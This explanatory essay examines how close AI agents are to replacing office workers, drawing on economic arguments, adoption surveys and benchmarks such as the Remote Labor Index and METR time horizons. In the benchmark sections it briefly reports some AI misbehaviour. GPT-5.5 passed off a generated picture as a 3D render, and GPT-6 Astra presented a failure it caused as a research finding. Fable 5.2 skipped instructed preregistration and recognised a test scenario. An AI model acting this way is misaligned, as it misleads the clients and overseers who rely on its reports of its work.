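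But someone has to build the practice tasks. A $470 million programme to teach accounting looked cheap because it could serve 1.4 million accountants, whereas tasks based on the biologist's slides would serve one laboratory. People in the industry quoted Epoch AI $200 to $2,000 per task, so even 100 tasks would cost her employer between $20,000 and $200,000, and the laboratory might then start preparing its slides differently. The model could perhaps turn a user's comments into practice tasks by itself, which would remove most of that cost, but Patel thought this sounded really hard.

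Another reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, by a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, described a cruder route in which the lab retrains the model every week, and later every day, on whatever its copies have been doing at work. In the scenario, this is a clumsy solution from early 2027 that better methods replace within months. Retraining this way would still be possible if algorithms stopped improving. The co-author also gives even odds of proper continual learning by the end of 2028, but that estimate doesn't support Bricken's argument because it assumes that AI will have sped up algorithmic research by then.

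A well-known problem with repeated retraining is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind their continual backprop algorithm. If he is right, that supports Patel's side of the argument about a stall in algorithmic progress, because the cure requires changing the algorithm.

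Retraining would also pool the experience of every copy, which Douglas thought could make up for slow learning. Patel expects the benefit to shrink as copies multiply, since the millionth AI consultant is unlikely to see anything important that the others missed. Pooling also works best for knowledge that firms share, and a model can't learn how Patel likes his openings from the experience of other editors.

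### How Patel and Karpathy have changed their minds

Karpathy said in October 2025 that agents "just don't work" as employees. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December. He credited better models that could stay on a task for longer, as The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports. Agents therefore became very useful to him without continual learning, which counts against his own ten-year estimate, at least for programming. He still complained that models make wrong assumptions and build on them without asking, and that they need a person's judgment and taste. To be a drop-in worker rather than an assistant, an agent would need to acquire some taste of its own.

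Patel has changed his view more. In December 2025 he expected human-level continual learning to take another 5 to 10 years. He also found it "super implausible" that automated researchers would discover how to learn from experience without having a child's ability to learn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Watching AI solve famous mathematics problems convinced him that it would soon make similar progress in AI research, where results are also easy to check.

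Patel now accepts a timetable as fast as Douglas's, but because he expects algorithms to improve much faster than before. He hasn't accepted that today's algorithms would be enough. Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* on 24 November that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". Douglas had predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026, but Patel's evidence suggests it had not arrived by late November.

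## The case that jobs will change slowly even if AI can do the work

If a lab solved continual learning tomorrow, employers would still have to adopt the result, and many economists expect that to be the slow part. In his review for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil sorts opinion into three groups. The "alarmed" think AI will replace a large share of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. The "excited" think it will create more work for people than it takes away. The "patient" expect it to displace some workers and help others gradually, over several decades. He adds that more than one group could be right at different times, since adoption could be slow for years and then change could come abruptly if a research breakthrough removed the main obstacles.

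People who expect slow change argue that AI systems can't yet do many long and complicated tasks, that they are too unreliable at the ones they can do, and that firms take years to reorganise around them. An AI that could directly replace a human worker would, by definition, no longer have the first limitation. The other two could keep people in their jobs for some time after the technology was ready.

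### A job is more than its best-known task

Some of the most distant forecasts come from people who are trying to speed up automation. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize to automate all work. When Patel asked them in April 2025 when to expect a drop-in remote worker, Erdil said around 2045, and specified a system that could do "literally everything" people do remotely. Besiroglu's estimate was about five years earlier. An AI that could fill most vacancies in accounting, claims and marketing would meet Douglas's much lower standard, but it wouldn't meet Erdil's unless it could also do other remote work, such as directing an animated film.

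Their dates are forecasts of capability too, so they aren't direct evidence that firms will be slow, but their reasoning also applies to adoption. Patel asked how much their views would change if AI could book a flight by the end of 2026. Erdil expected it to do so by the end of 2025 and thought it would matter little, because booking is only a small part of what even a travel agent does. He thinks people who expect rapid automation imagine jobs to be much simpler than they are.

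Suppose AI takes over half the hours in a job and the other half takes as long as before. Each worker can then handle twice as many cases. If AI takes over 90% of the hours, each worker can handle no more than ten times as many cases as before, however fast the AI works, and the firm still needs a person for every case.

The tasks can also be hard to separate. Tawil gives the example of a financial manager who both builds financial models and decides what to invest in. The manager could leave the models to AI, but may want to work through one personally to understand its assumptions, or keep an analyst who can explain the first draft and argue about the conclusion.

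Besiroglu told Patel that in the decade or so before 2025, AI gained a major new ability about every three years, first in games, then in language, then in reasoning and mathematics. It might still need to learn to stay coherent over long tasks, act independently and make full use of images and other media, which would take roughly nine years at that rate. Each past gain had also come with about a thousandfold increase in training compute, and he thought compute could grow only another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before data centres and power plants took up a sizeable share of world output. But several gains could arrive at once, and Karpathy's sudden switch to coding with agents in late 2025 suggests that AI learned to stay coherent over long tasks sooner than Besiroglu's estimate implied, at least in programming.

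### Erdil's estimate from revenue

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) extrapolates from revenue because it is more objective than how impressive the models seem. He argues that no benchmark measures how close AI is to automating remote work. He puts the pay for jobs that people could do from home at about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and $20 trillion worldwide. NVIDIA, the main supplier of AI chips, sold about $100 billion worth of processors in 2024. If that revenue doubled every year, it would take between seven and eight years to reach $20 trillion.

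Since early 2023, though, NVIDIA's annual revenue had been growing by a steady $20 billion each quarter, and at that rate the same increase would take about 250 years. Erdil expects something in between. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, and then growth slowed tenfold. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

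A weakness of this method is that it assumes AI would cost as much as the people it replaced. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the price, the threshold would be $2 trillion, only a little over four doublings away. Prices are falling quickly. Ramp, a corporate card company, tracks its business customers' spending on AI, and its *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that the average price of a million tokens fell 21% in one month in autumn 2026.

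Erdil has also been too cautious about revenue before. In a March 2025 discussion with Barnett, he recalled predicting in 2023 that leading labs might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years. OpenAI alone expected $35 billion in 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). By the time of the March discussion, Erdil had cut his estimate of the time until AI could do any remote job from 40 years to 30, and the essay a month later cut it again. Besiroglu told Patel that AI revenue of $100 billion would barely change his view but that $500 billion would.

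### Reorganising the firm and answering for mistakes

A firm that buys a capable AI system has to connect it to the software and records it already uses. Tawil describes obstacles to adoption: company records scattered across dozens of programs in incompatible formats, security holes that AI models introduce, and unsettled questions about who is liable for a costly error. Licensing rules in medicine, law and finance also restrict which tasks an AI may perform. People who expect slow change often cite electricity. Factories took more than forty years to get its full benefit because their owners had to redesign the factory floor.

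Poor reliability can add to the cost in ways that aren't obvious from accuracy figures. If an AI gets 99% of invoices right and nobody knows which 1% are wrong, someone may have to check them all. If an invoice takes ten minutes to process by hand and seven to check, the firm saves three minutes per invoice, even though the AI did the whole task and was almost always right. People also make mistakes, as Tawil acknowledges, but managers know roughly what kind to expect.

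Executives give similar reasons for delay. Deloitte surveyed 501 senior US business leaders between April and June 2026. According to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), 72% said the lack of unified, accessible data was a barrier to wider use of AI agents, 70% cited an inability to trust and govern them, and 67% cited the cost and complexity of integration. Only 5% called their business processes highly prepared.

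Trust can also fall as firms gain experience. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two VentureBeat surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% said they let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August, the share was 56%. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect who answered, so it is weak evidence of a trend, but it suggests that many firms have not yet decided how much freedom to allow agents.

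Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, argues in a 2026 essay for the technology news site GeekWire that displacement is coming but will take longer than many people expect. He discusses a note by economists at the trading firm Citadel Securities, who argue that automation limits itself because, if every firm automated at once, demand would push up the price of compute until a person was cheaper than the AI. Etzioni calls this limit only a "speed bump", because the cost of running a model has been falling about tenfold a year per token, though more slowly per task, since newer models use more tokens. He accepts the economists' other point, that institutions slow automation, but thinks they will only delay displacement.

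### What firms were doing with AI in 2026

The share of firms that use AI depends heavily on how one counts. A Federal Reserve note (2026) lists estimates for late 2025 ranging from 18% to 78%. The lower figure, from the Census Bureau, gives a two-person shop the same weight as a bank. The higher figure, from an Atlanta Fed survey, weights firms by their number of employees, so it approximates the share of workers whose employer uses AI at all. TechInformed reports that the Census Bureau's measure had risen to just over 21% by the second quarter of 2026, close to what firms had predicted six months earlier.

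In these figures, a firm counts as an AI user whether AI handles half its paperwork or drafts one email. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, give more detail from about 117,000 businesses that answered extra Census Bureau questions between November 2025 and February 2026. Two-thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help people with tasks. Of the firms where AI had replaced tasks, 71% said it had replaced only a small number. Just 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment, but such cuts were more common at firms that used AI in more parts of the business and had invested more in it. Few firms had yet gone that far, so the 2% is a poor guide to what happens when they do. The survey's response rate was also only about 10%.

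AI agents are spreading mainly in big companies. McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Deloitte used a stricter test, and News Anyway reports that it found only 15% of companies had co-ordinated groups of agents in full production.

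Spending is even more uneven. In October 2026 the median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the top 1% typically spent about $10,200. At that rate, the top firms would spend more than $120,000 per employee in a year, well above what the average US accountant earns. Those firms are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. The share from customer service and support rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, so AI may now be moving into a second kind of office work.

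Ramp's economists, Ara Kharazian and Ryan Stevens, also looked for signs that agents were working unsupervised. They expected autonomous agents to spread AI use more evenly across the week, since software doesn't need weekends off. Instead, Freedom Bunker reports that Sunday's share of business token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, which was about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. They concluded that employees start and supervise most AI use during working hours. That is probably right for now, but the test could miss some autonomous work. An agent that processes invoices unsupervised would still be busiest from Monday to Friday, because that is when suppliers send them.

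A quarterly survey of working-age Americans provides the best measure of how much work AI assists. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the previous week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The share of all work hours in which people used it rose less in percentage points, from 4.1% to 6.3%. By their own estimates, it saved them 2.2% of their hours.

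White-collar figures are higher. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) estimates that generative AI assists 15.1% of work hours in computing and mathematical jobs, up from 9.2% in late 2024. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that workers in business and financial jobs saved 3.2% of their hours in early 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Respondents choose from broad ranges such as "1 to 4 hours" a day, so the share of hours assisted is a midpoint between a low and a high estimate.

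This survey could miss the change Douglas forecasts because employees report only on their own hours. If an insurer gave all its simple claims to an AI and no employee touched them, the assisted share wouldn't rise. The survey is good evidence that in mid-2026 most people still used AI as an assistant for only part of their working hours, but it would be slow to show AI acting as a drop-in worker.

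### What happens to jobs when the work gets cheaper

Even where AI does much of the work, employment may not fall, because customers may buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Tawil quotes the economist David Autor, who writes that demand for healthcare, education and computer code "appears almost limitless".

A simple calculation shows what this argument requires. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the tasks in a service at no cost, so that each unit of the service needs only 1 − *s* as much human labour as before. If wages are the only cost and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, the price also falls to 1 − *s* of its old level. The price elasticity of demand, *e*, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If *e* is constant, sales become (1 − *s*)^(−*e*) times what they were. Employment is sales multiplied by the labour in each unit, so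 as a multiple of its old level it is

(1 − *s*) × (1 − *s*)^(−*e*) = (1 − *s*)^(1 − *e*).

| Share of tasks AI does | Change in employment, *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | −1.1% | 0 | +1.1% |
| 50% | −29% | 0 | +41% |
| 90% | −68% | 0 | +216% |
| 100% | −100% | −100% | −100% |

The first row uses the share of hours that Americans said AI was saving them. At that level, the effect on jobs would be hard to detect either way. In the second row, AI halves the price, and employment falls unless customers buy at least twice as much. Tawil doubts that firms would litigate twice as much if legal services cost half as much, so lawyers may be in the left-hand column.

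If AI cuts the labor needed per unit by 90% and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, employment more than triples, but only because customers buy about 32 times as much. Few services could sell that much more. Elasticity usually falls as people get enough of something, as happened with food. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, farm productivity grew faster than demand for food, and agricultural employment collapsed.

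The last row differs from the others because AI does all the work. Each unit then takes no human labour, so employment is zero no matter how much people buy. Cheaper output can therefore protect jobs when AI does most of the work, but only if people still do the rest. That makes it very important whether a few tasks in each job stay beyond AI's abilities.

The calculation overstates job growth because it assumes that the whole price consists of wages. Suppose wages are only half the price and AI does half the tasks. The price then falls by 25%, and even with an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by only 54%. Employment falls by 23% instead of rising by 41%. The result is similar if firms keep part of the saving as profit or have to pay for the AI. Supermarket checkouts are an extreme case. If four self-service machines and one attendant replace four cashiers, customers will not buy the four times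 as many groceries needed to keep four people employed.

It also leaves out some things that favour workers. Firms may invent new tasks for people or use the technology to make new products. One study that Tawil cites suggests that Finnish firms which adopted automated machinery between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23%. But growing firms may also be the most likely to buy machines, and some of their growth may have come from taking business from rivals. Customers who save money on accounting can spend it elsewhere, which creates jobs in other occupations. Etzioni objects that this works only if enough people have money to spend. If the gains go mainly to the very rich, he argues, their extra spending won't keep the economy going.

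### Would a drop-in worker avoid the delay?

Aschenbrenner expected that firms could take on a drop-in AI worker without most of this reorganisation, just as they can hire an accountant without rebuilding their computer systems.

With a drop-in AI worker, two of the three barriers in the Deloitte survey, scattered data and difficult integration, would matter much less, because new hires cope with them all the time. Electricity would also be a poor comparison, since owners had to redesign their factories around electric motors, whereas a drop-in worker would fit into an office designed for people.

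The third barrier, trust, would be harder to remove. A firm can discipline an accountant who signs off false accounts, and a professional body can take away the accountant's licence. These penalties would have little effect on an AI, so someone else has to accept the blame. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, whereas human staff make different ones. A firm that used a thousand copies of one AI to handle claims could make the same error on every claim in the same afternoon. Managers and insurers would have good reason to start with a small trial, even if the system was better than their staff on average.

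But liability and licensing rules protect some jobs much better than others. If the law requires a qualified person to sign an audit, the firm must keep someone to sign it but may not need the junior staff who prepare it. In the calculation above, one remaining human task keeps *s* below 100%, so employment can't reach zero but can still fall a lot.

New companies could also make the speed at which old ones adapt less important. Tawil describes start-ups in law, banking and insurance that are building themselves around AI. They have no old workflows to redesign and could take customers from firms that do. In one experiment he cites, researchers at INSEAD and Harvard Business School randomly chose early-stage start-ups for training in using AI, and those firms earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. The experiment compared start-ups with each other, so it doesn't show that they can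 beat an established bank. A new law firm also still needs licensed lawyers and clients who trust it.

Established firms' plans are compatible with Douglas's later date but hardly with his earlier one. News Anyway reports that in the Deloitte survey, 31% of businesses expected to have rebuilt their processes around agents by 2028, and 74% by 2030. If they are right, even the slow route of reorganising would take most of them only a few years. But executives have recently overestimated how fast AI would change their workforces. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% expected AI to reduce their total employment over the following year. A year later, Tinkoff and colleagues found that only about half that share reported a reduction.

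## How much paid office work AI agents can finish now

Most AI tests are a poor guide to how much paid work agents can finish, because they use exercises invented for the test. Some newer ones use work that clients or employers paid people to do. The best known is the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built with the data company Scale AI. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. Anthropic now reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026.

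### Freelance projects

The projects come from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The researchers started with 550 finished jobs and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and good enough. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* puts the median project at 11.5 hours of human work and $200. Some very large projects raise the mean to 28.9 hours and about $633. In one example from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. In another, a client supplied a voice recording and asked for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

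The agent gets the client's brief and files and works alone. Three human reviewers then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, so an agent gets no credit for work that is nearly good enough. An average freelancer couldn't expect a perfect score, since their work wouldn't match the original freelancer's every time.

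When the benchmark came out, 45.6% of the failed projects were amateurish and 35.7% had missing or unfinished parts. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, logos and other images, written reports and data retrieval.

The table converts each published rate into a number of projects.

| Reported | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
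| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The Center for AI Safety first gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that reviewers had judged only 218 of Fable 5's projects when the US government temporarily restricted access to the model. The later score of 15.8% is consistent with a review of the full set of projects.

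Anthropic published the November scores on the model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, which doesn't name the judges. The benchmark's owners probably helped Anthropic, since they keep 230 of the 240 projects private and all four of Anthropic's scores match a whole number of projects out of 240. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, normally does the judging. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at "high" effort, which isn't its top setting, so the model might be able to score higher.

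### Better models and a better set-up

The test conditions have changed since October 2025, when each agent could use up to $30 of computing per project and worked either by typing commands or by operating a mouse and keyboard. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was running the models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, tools that programmers use every day, and had added a tool for viewing the screen and clicking. Each agent had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours to work, and a powerful graphics processor if it needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more.

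The Center also added a second agent to act as a demanding client. This critic opens the files, checks them against the brief and sends the work back until it finds no more problems or the money runs out. Agents tend to overrate their own work, and the Center found that the critic improved the results.

Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore probably came from the set-up. But the models have clearly improved too. Fable 5 did nearly twice as well as Opus 4.8 in the same kind of scaffold, and Fable 5.2 did more than twice as well as Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's table. A firm can use the model and the scaffold together, so it has no reason to care how much of the gain came from each. The distinction matters more for estimating how much progress would continue if algorithms stopped improving.

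The November jump is surprising because Fable 5.2 made much smaller gains on several other tests. Zvi Mowshowitz compares it with earlier Claude models in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Scores rose from 53% to 55% on the strict version of OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating computer programs, and from 6.4% to 7.2% on the Legal Agent Benchmark. But they rose from 49% to 75% on BenchCAD 2.1, a test of computer-aided design, when the models had no tools. The RLI includes a lot of 3D modelling, architecture and animation, so better handling of shapes and images may explain much of the jump.

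Mowshowitz considers the RLI result a large and important gain that shows the model can do tasks that were previously impossible. That seems right for design work, but the result is weaker evidence about bookkeeping or insurance claims, which have little in common with tasks like redesigning a ring.

The RLI also leaves out much of what office workers do. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It excludes physical labour, work that takes a long time to evaluate (such as improving a website's search ranking), and projects that need direct contact with the client (such as customer service and tutoring). If the brief is ambiguous, an agent has to guess, whereas a freelancer could ask the client or show them a draft.

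### Why people still judge the work

Having experts inspect 240 projects for every new model is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge. Its researchers adjusted the judge until it passed about the same share of four older models' projects as human reviewers had (3.3%). On two newer models, the judge passed more than twice as many projects as people had. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human reviewers, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%.

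For example, a client asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it. AI agents are still poor at using software in this way, so an AI judge has the same weakness as the agent it is judging.

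The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so AI grading can still help identify the better of two models. But its pass rates can be badly wrong.

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, adds only limited evidence about how much paid work agents can finish. OpenAI found that its automatic grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and says the grader can't fully replace them. A later version, GDPval-AA v2, rates models relative to each other, as chess ratings do for players. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* reported ratings of 1,846 for Opus 5.5 and 1,735 for Fable 5.1 in September 2026. On the usual chess scale, Opus 5.5's 111-point lead means its work would win about 65% of direct comparisons, but a client might still reject both models' work.

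OpenAI also has an internal successor to GDPval, called GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra in November. This again measures progress between models, not how much of the work is good enough for an employer to use.

### Testing AI on Epoch AI's own work

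Epoch AI has tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The models have to find the relevant background, use tools and deal with the same complications as the staff, and Epoch judges the results by the criteria it uses for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in October, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two in its title, and found that none met the standard for employees.

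In one of the failed tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. A new researcher might make that mistake too, but GPT-6 Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone who used the report without checking the experiment would have drawn a false conclusion.

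Fable 5.1 did badly at a design task for a different reason. Epoch gave it many examples of the organisation's style and asked for a graphic, but it put so much information in the chart that it was hard to read. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple, clear one. Hong and colleagues found that models were generally better at clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgment or pick up a pattern from examples.

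A model can meet two-thirds of the criteria and still fail every task. Suppose a task has ten criteria and the model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. To get half of such tasks fully right, it would have to meet each criterion 93% of the time. In practice the criteria aren't independent, and the ones that models miss tend to be the hardest. For instance, models can suggest promising research directions but struggle to turn them into feasible experiments. Going from 65% to 100% may therefore be much harder than it looks.

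Other tests show the same gap between partial credit and finished work. Agents' Last Exam v1.1 has 122 public tasks from 55 branches of industry, all with checkable results. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* with a pass rate of 45.9%.

| Test | Model | Partial credit | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 77.4% | 45.9% |
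| OSWorld 2.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 89% | 55% |
| Epoch's staff tasks, October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 65% | None |

Fable 5.2 satisfied the RLI's reviewers on 99 projects but did not meet the standard for an Epoch employee. One reason is that Epoch's set leaves out work that AI can already do, while the RLI kept its easier projects. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks makes the set a better test of new models, but a worse measure of how much of Epoch's work AI could take over. The results also differ because the RLI counts individual successes across a great variety of projects, while Epoch asks whether a model is good enough at a kind of work for the organisation to hand it over.

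In a similar, earlier test by Epoch, senior researcher Anson Ho gave AI some of his own tasks. It failed them all, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

### How long a task agents can manage

METR bases its time horizons on several attempts by each agent at about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to the results, which METR describes with a formula equivalent to

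*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human expert, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, or a day and a half of work, in March 2026. With a *β* of 0.6, its 80% horizon would be 1.2 hours, which is close to METR's own result. The horizon therefore depends heavily on how reliable the agent has to be, and most employers would want it to succeed more than 80% of the time.

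AI agents' failures are concentrated in certain tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that identified the reliable third could use the agent for those tasks and expect a success rate above 50%.

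In May 2026, METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and few take close to that long, so a handful of results can change the strongest models' horizons by several hours.

Opus 4.6's time horizon had already proved sensitive to the choice of tasks, falling from about 12 hours to just over 7 when METR left out publicly available ones. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the model was simply very good at a few of them that involved improving the performance of AI systems.

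Models occasionally fail tasks that take people only a few minutes. These failures make the fitted curve slope more gently, which lengthens the 50% horizon. When METR recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was better, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled. The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its human experts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length.

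Even if an eight-hour time horizon were accurate, it wouldn't mean that AI could automate an eight-hour working day. METR compares agents with people who are new to the work, such as freelancers or recent hires, and an experienced employee can do far more in the same time. Douglas predicted an AI that could start as a new hire does, so the comparison is fair for the first day but becomes less fair as the person learns the job, which is Patel's argument about continual learning.

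The kind of work matters too, and METR expects time horizons to differ enormously between fields. The RLI supports this. The Center for AI Safety couldn't calculate time horizons from it because the models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. AI could finish in minutes some programming and digital art that would take a person hours, but it couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, even when a professional could do so quickly.

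METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions, results that a computer can check and no colleagues to deal with. In METR's experiments, agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. A software team may still reject code that passes every test.

In September 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, using five tasks chosen mainly to test whether the model could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concluded that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". That is a demanding standard, but these are the office jobs Anthropic understands best and has strong reason to automate. Fable 5.2, which came out seven weeks later, is stronger at technical work, so this conclusion may not fully apply to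 it.

### From finishing a project to holding a job

An agent that can finish 41.3% of projects could already save a design firm a lot of work. Suppose the firm gives every project to the agent, and a professional checks each result and redoes the failures from scratch. The firm saves time as long as checking takes less than the agent's success rate multiplied by the time the project takes by hand. For a project that takes 11.5 hours by hand, checking would have had to take less than 17 minutes at the October 2025 success rate of 2.5%. At 41.3%, it can take up to 4 hours 45 minutes. If checking takes one hour, the firm needs an average of about 7 hours 45 minutes of human work per project, a third less than before.

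That could be enough for some firms to employ fewer designers, even though the agent isn't a drop-in worker. But these firms would find the work harder to check than the RLI's reviewers did, because the reviewers had a professional's version to compare it with. The firms would need people who can tell when a good-looking picture comes from a bad 3D model, and those people would have to check every model, as with the invoices.

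AI agents' work would need less checking if they were consistently right. In AA-AnalystAgent, another test in OpenAI's November results, models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid health programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts. It got more than a third wrong at least once, and someone who asked only once could not easily tell which ones. Legal work is harder still. Mowshowitz reports scores of 7.2% for Fable 5.2 and 8.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the Legal Agent Benchmark.

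RLI projects also begin after the client has decided what they want, written it down and gathered the files. In many office jobs, employees do this themselves. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who had early access to Fable 5.2, gave it much vaguer instructions and described the results in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He asked it to create a fun version of a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the next was a children's game that involved ringing bells. Each time, the model fixed the problem within minutes, but Mollick had to point it out first.

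Mollick estimates that the finished course would have taken people months, and he found no major errors in it. So the model had most of the skill the project needed, but depended on him to see what was wrong. Epoch's cluttered chart showed much the same weakness, and Patel had a similar difficulty getting a model to learn what makes a good opening.

Mollick also asked for an original research paper. Fable 5.2 chose a good question about the fees for registering a company, found public data and wrote an analysis that Mollick rated above what he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But the paper ran to 182 pages because the model added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. It also didn't preregister its methods as he had told it to, which would probably hurt an employer's trust more than the length. Preregistering means publishing the methods before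 doing the analysis, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. The model kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after earlier results were in.

Vending-Bench, a test from the company Andon Labs, comes closer to an ongoing job. An AI runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and tries to make as much money as it can. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 performed disappointingly. It placed small orders and missed bulk discounts, paid 40% more for its stock and had trouble with memory. It also suspected, correctly, that customer complaints and failed suppliers were part of a test, so the result may be a poor guide to how it would treat real customers. The memory problems are more worrying, because running a real business would also mean keeping track of orders and suppliers for months.

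Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a real business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water systems local governments were planning to build. It then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed in the plan at the end of a semester.

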